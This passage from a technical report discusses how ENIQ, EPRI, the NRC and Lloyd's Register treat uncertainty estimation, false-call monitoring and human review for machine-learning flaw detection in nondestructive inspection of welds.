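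ENIQ gives uncertainty a limited role. It suggests estimating how much a model's predictions depend on its training data, either with a model that gives probabilities or by comparing several trained models. These estimates are evidence about the model as a whole. ENIQ does not call for an uncertainty score on each item the model inspects in use, or for a rule that refers uncertain items to a person.

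ENIQ also recommends monitoring the false-call rate as an early warning. Sound metal is far more common than flaws, so a model given unfamiliar data should make many more false calls before anyone notices a missed flaw. In Elen and colleagues' tests on steel specimens, this warning would have worked for the network that reported flaws in more than half of the sound samples, but not for the one that missed every flaw and made no false calls.

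### Analysis without human review

According to EPRI Journal, regulators support current uses, in which analysts stay involved, but fully automated analysis would need "substantial additional evidence and regulatory changes". The journal doesn't specify how much evidence or which rules would have to change. In slides from 2021, the NRC lists machine-learning research that should give it a technical basis for deciding on exemptions and changes to inspection codes. Elen and colleagues, whose work for the NRC is part of this research, describe current development as focused on assisting analysts. Under the *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE* from Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, AI may likewise support a decision, but qualified people remain responsible for the outcome.

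Under ENIQ's fourth use, a fully automated system would need to be qualified to judge the type and size of flaws as well as to find them. In EPRI's field trial, more than half of the flags came from welds and mechanical marks that an analyst had to examine and dismiss. A system without an analyst would have to dismiss these itself without also dismissing cracks that look like them, and the test that the model passed at Ringhals did not measure that ability.
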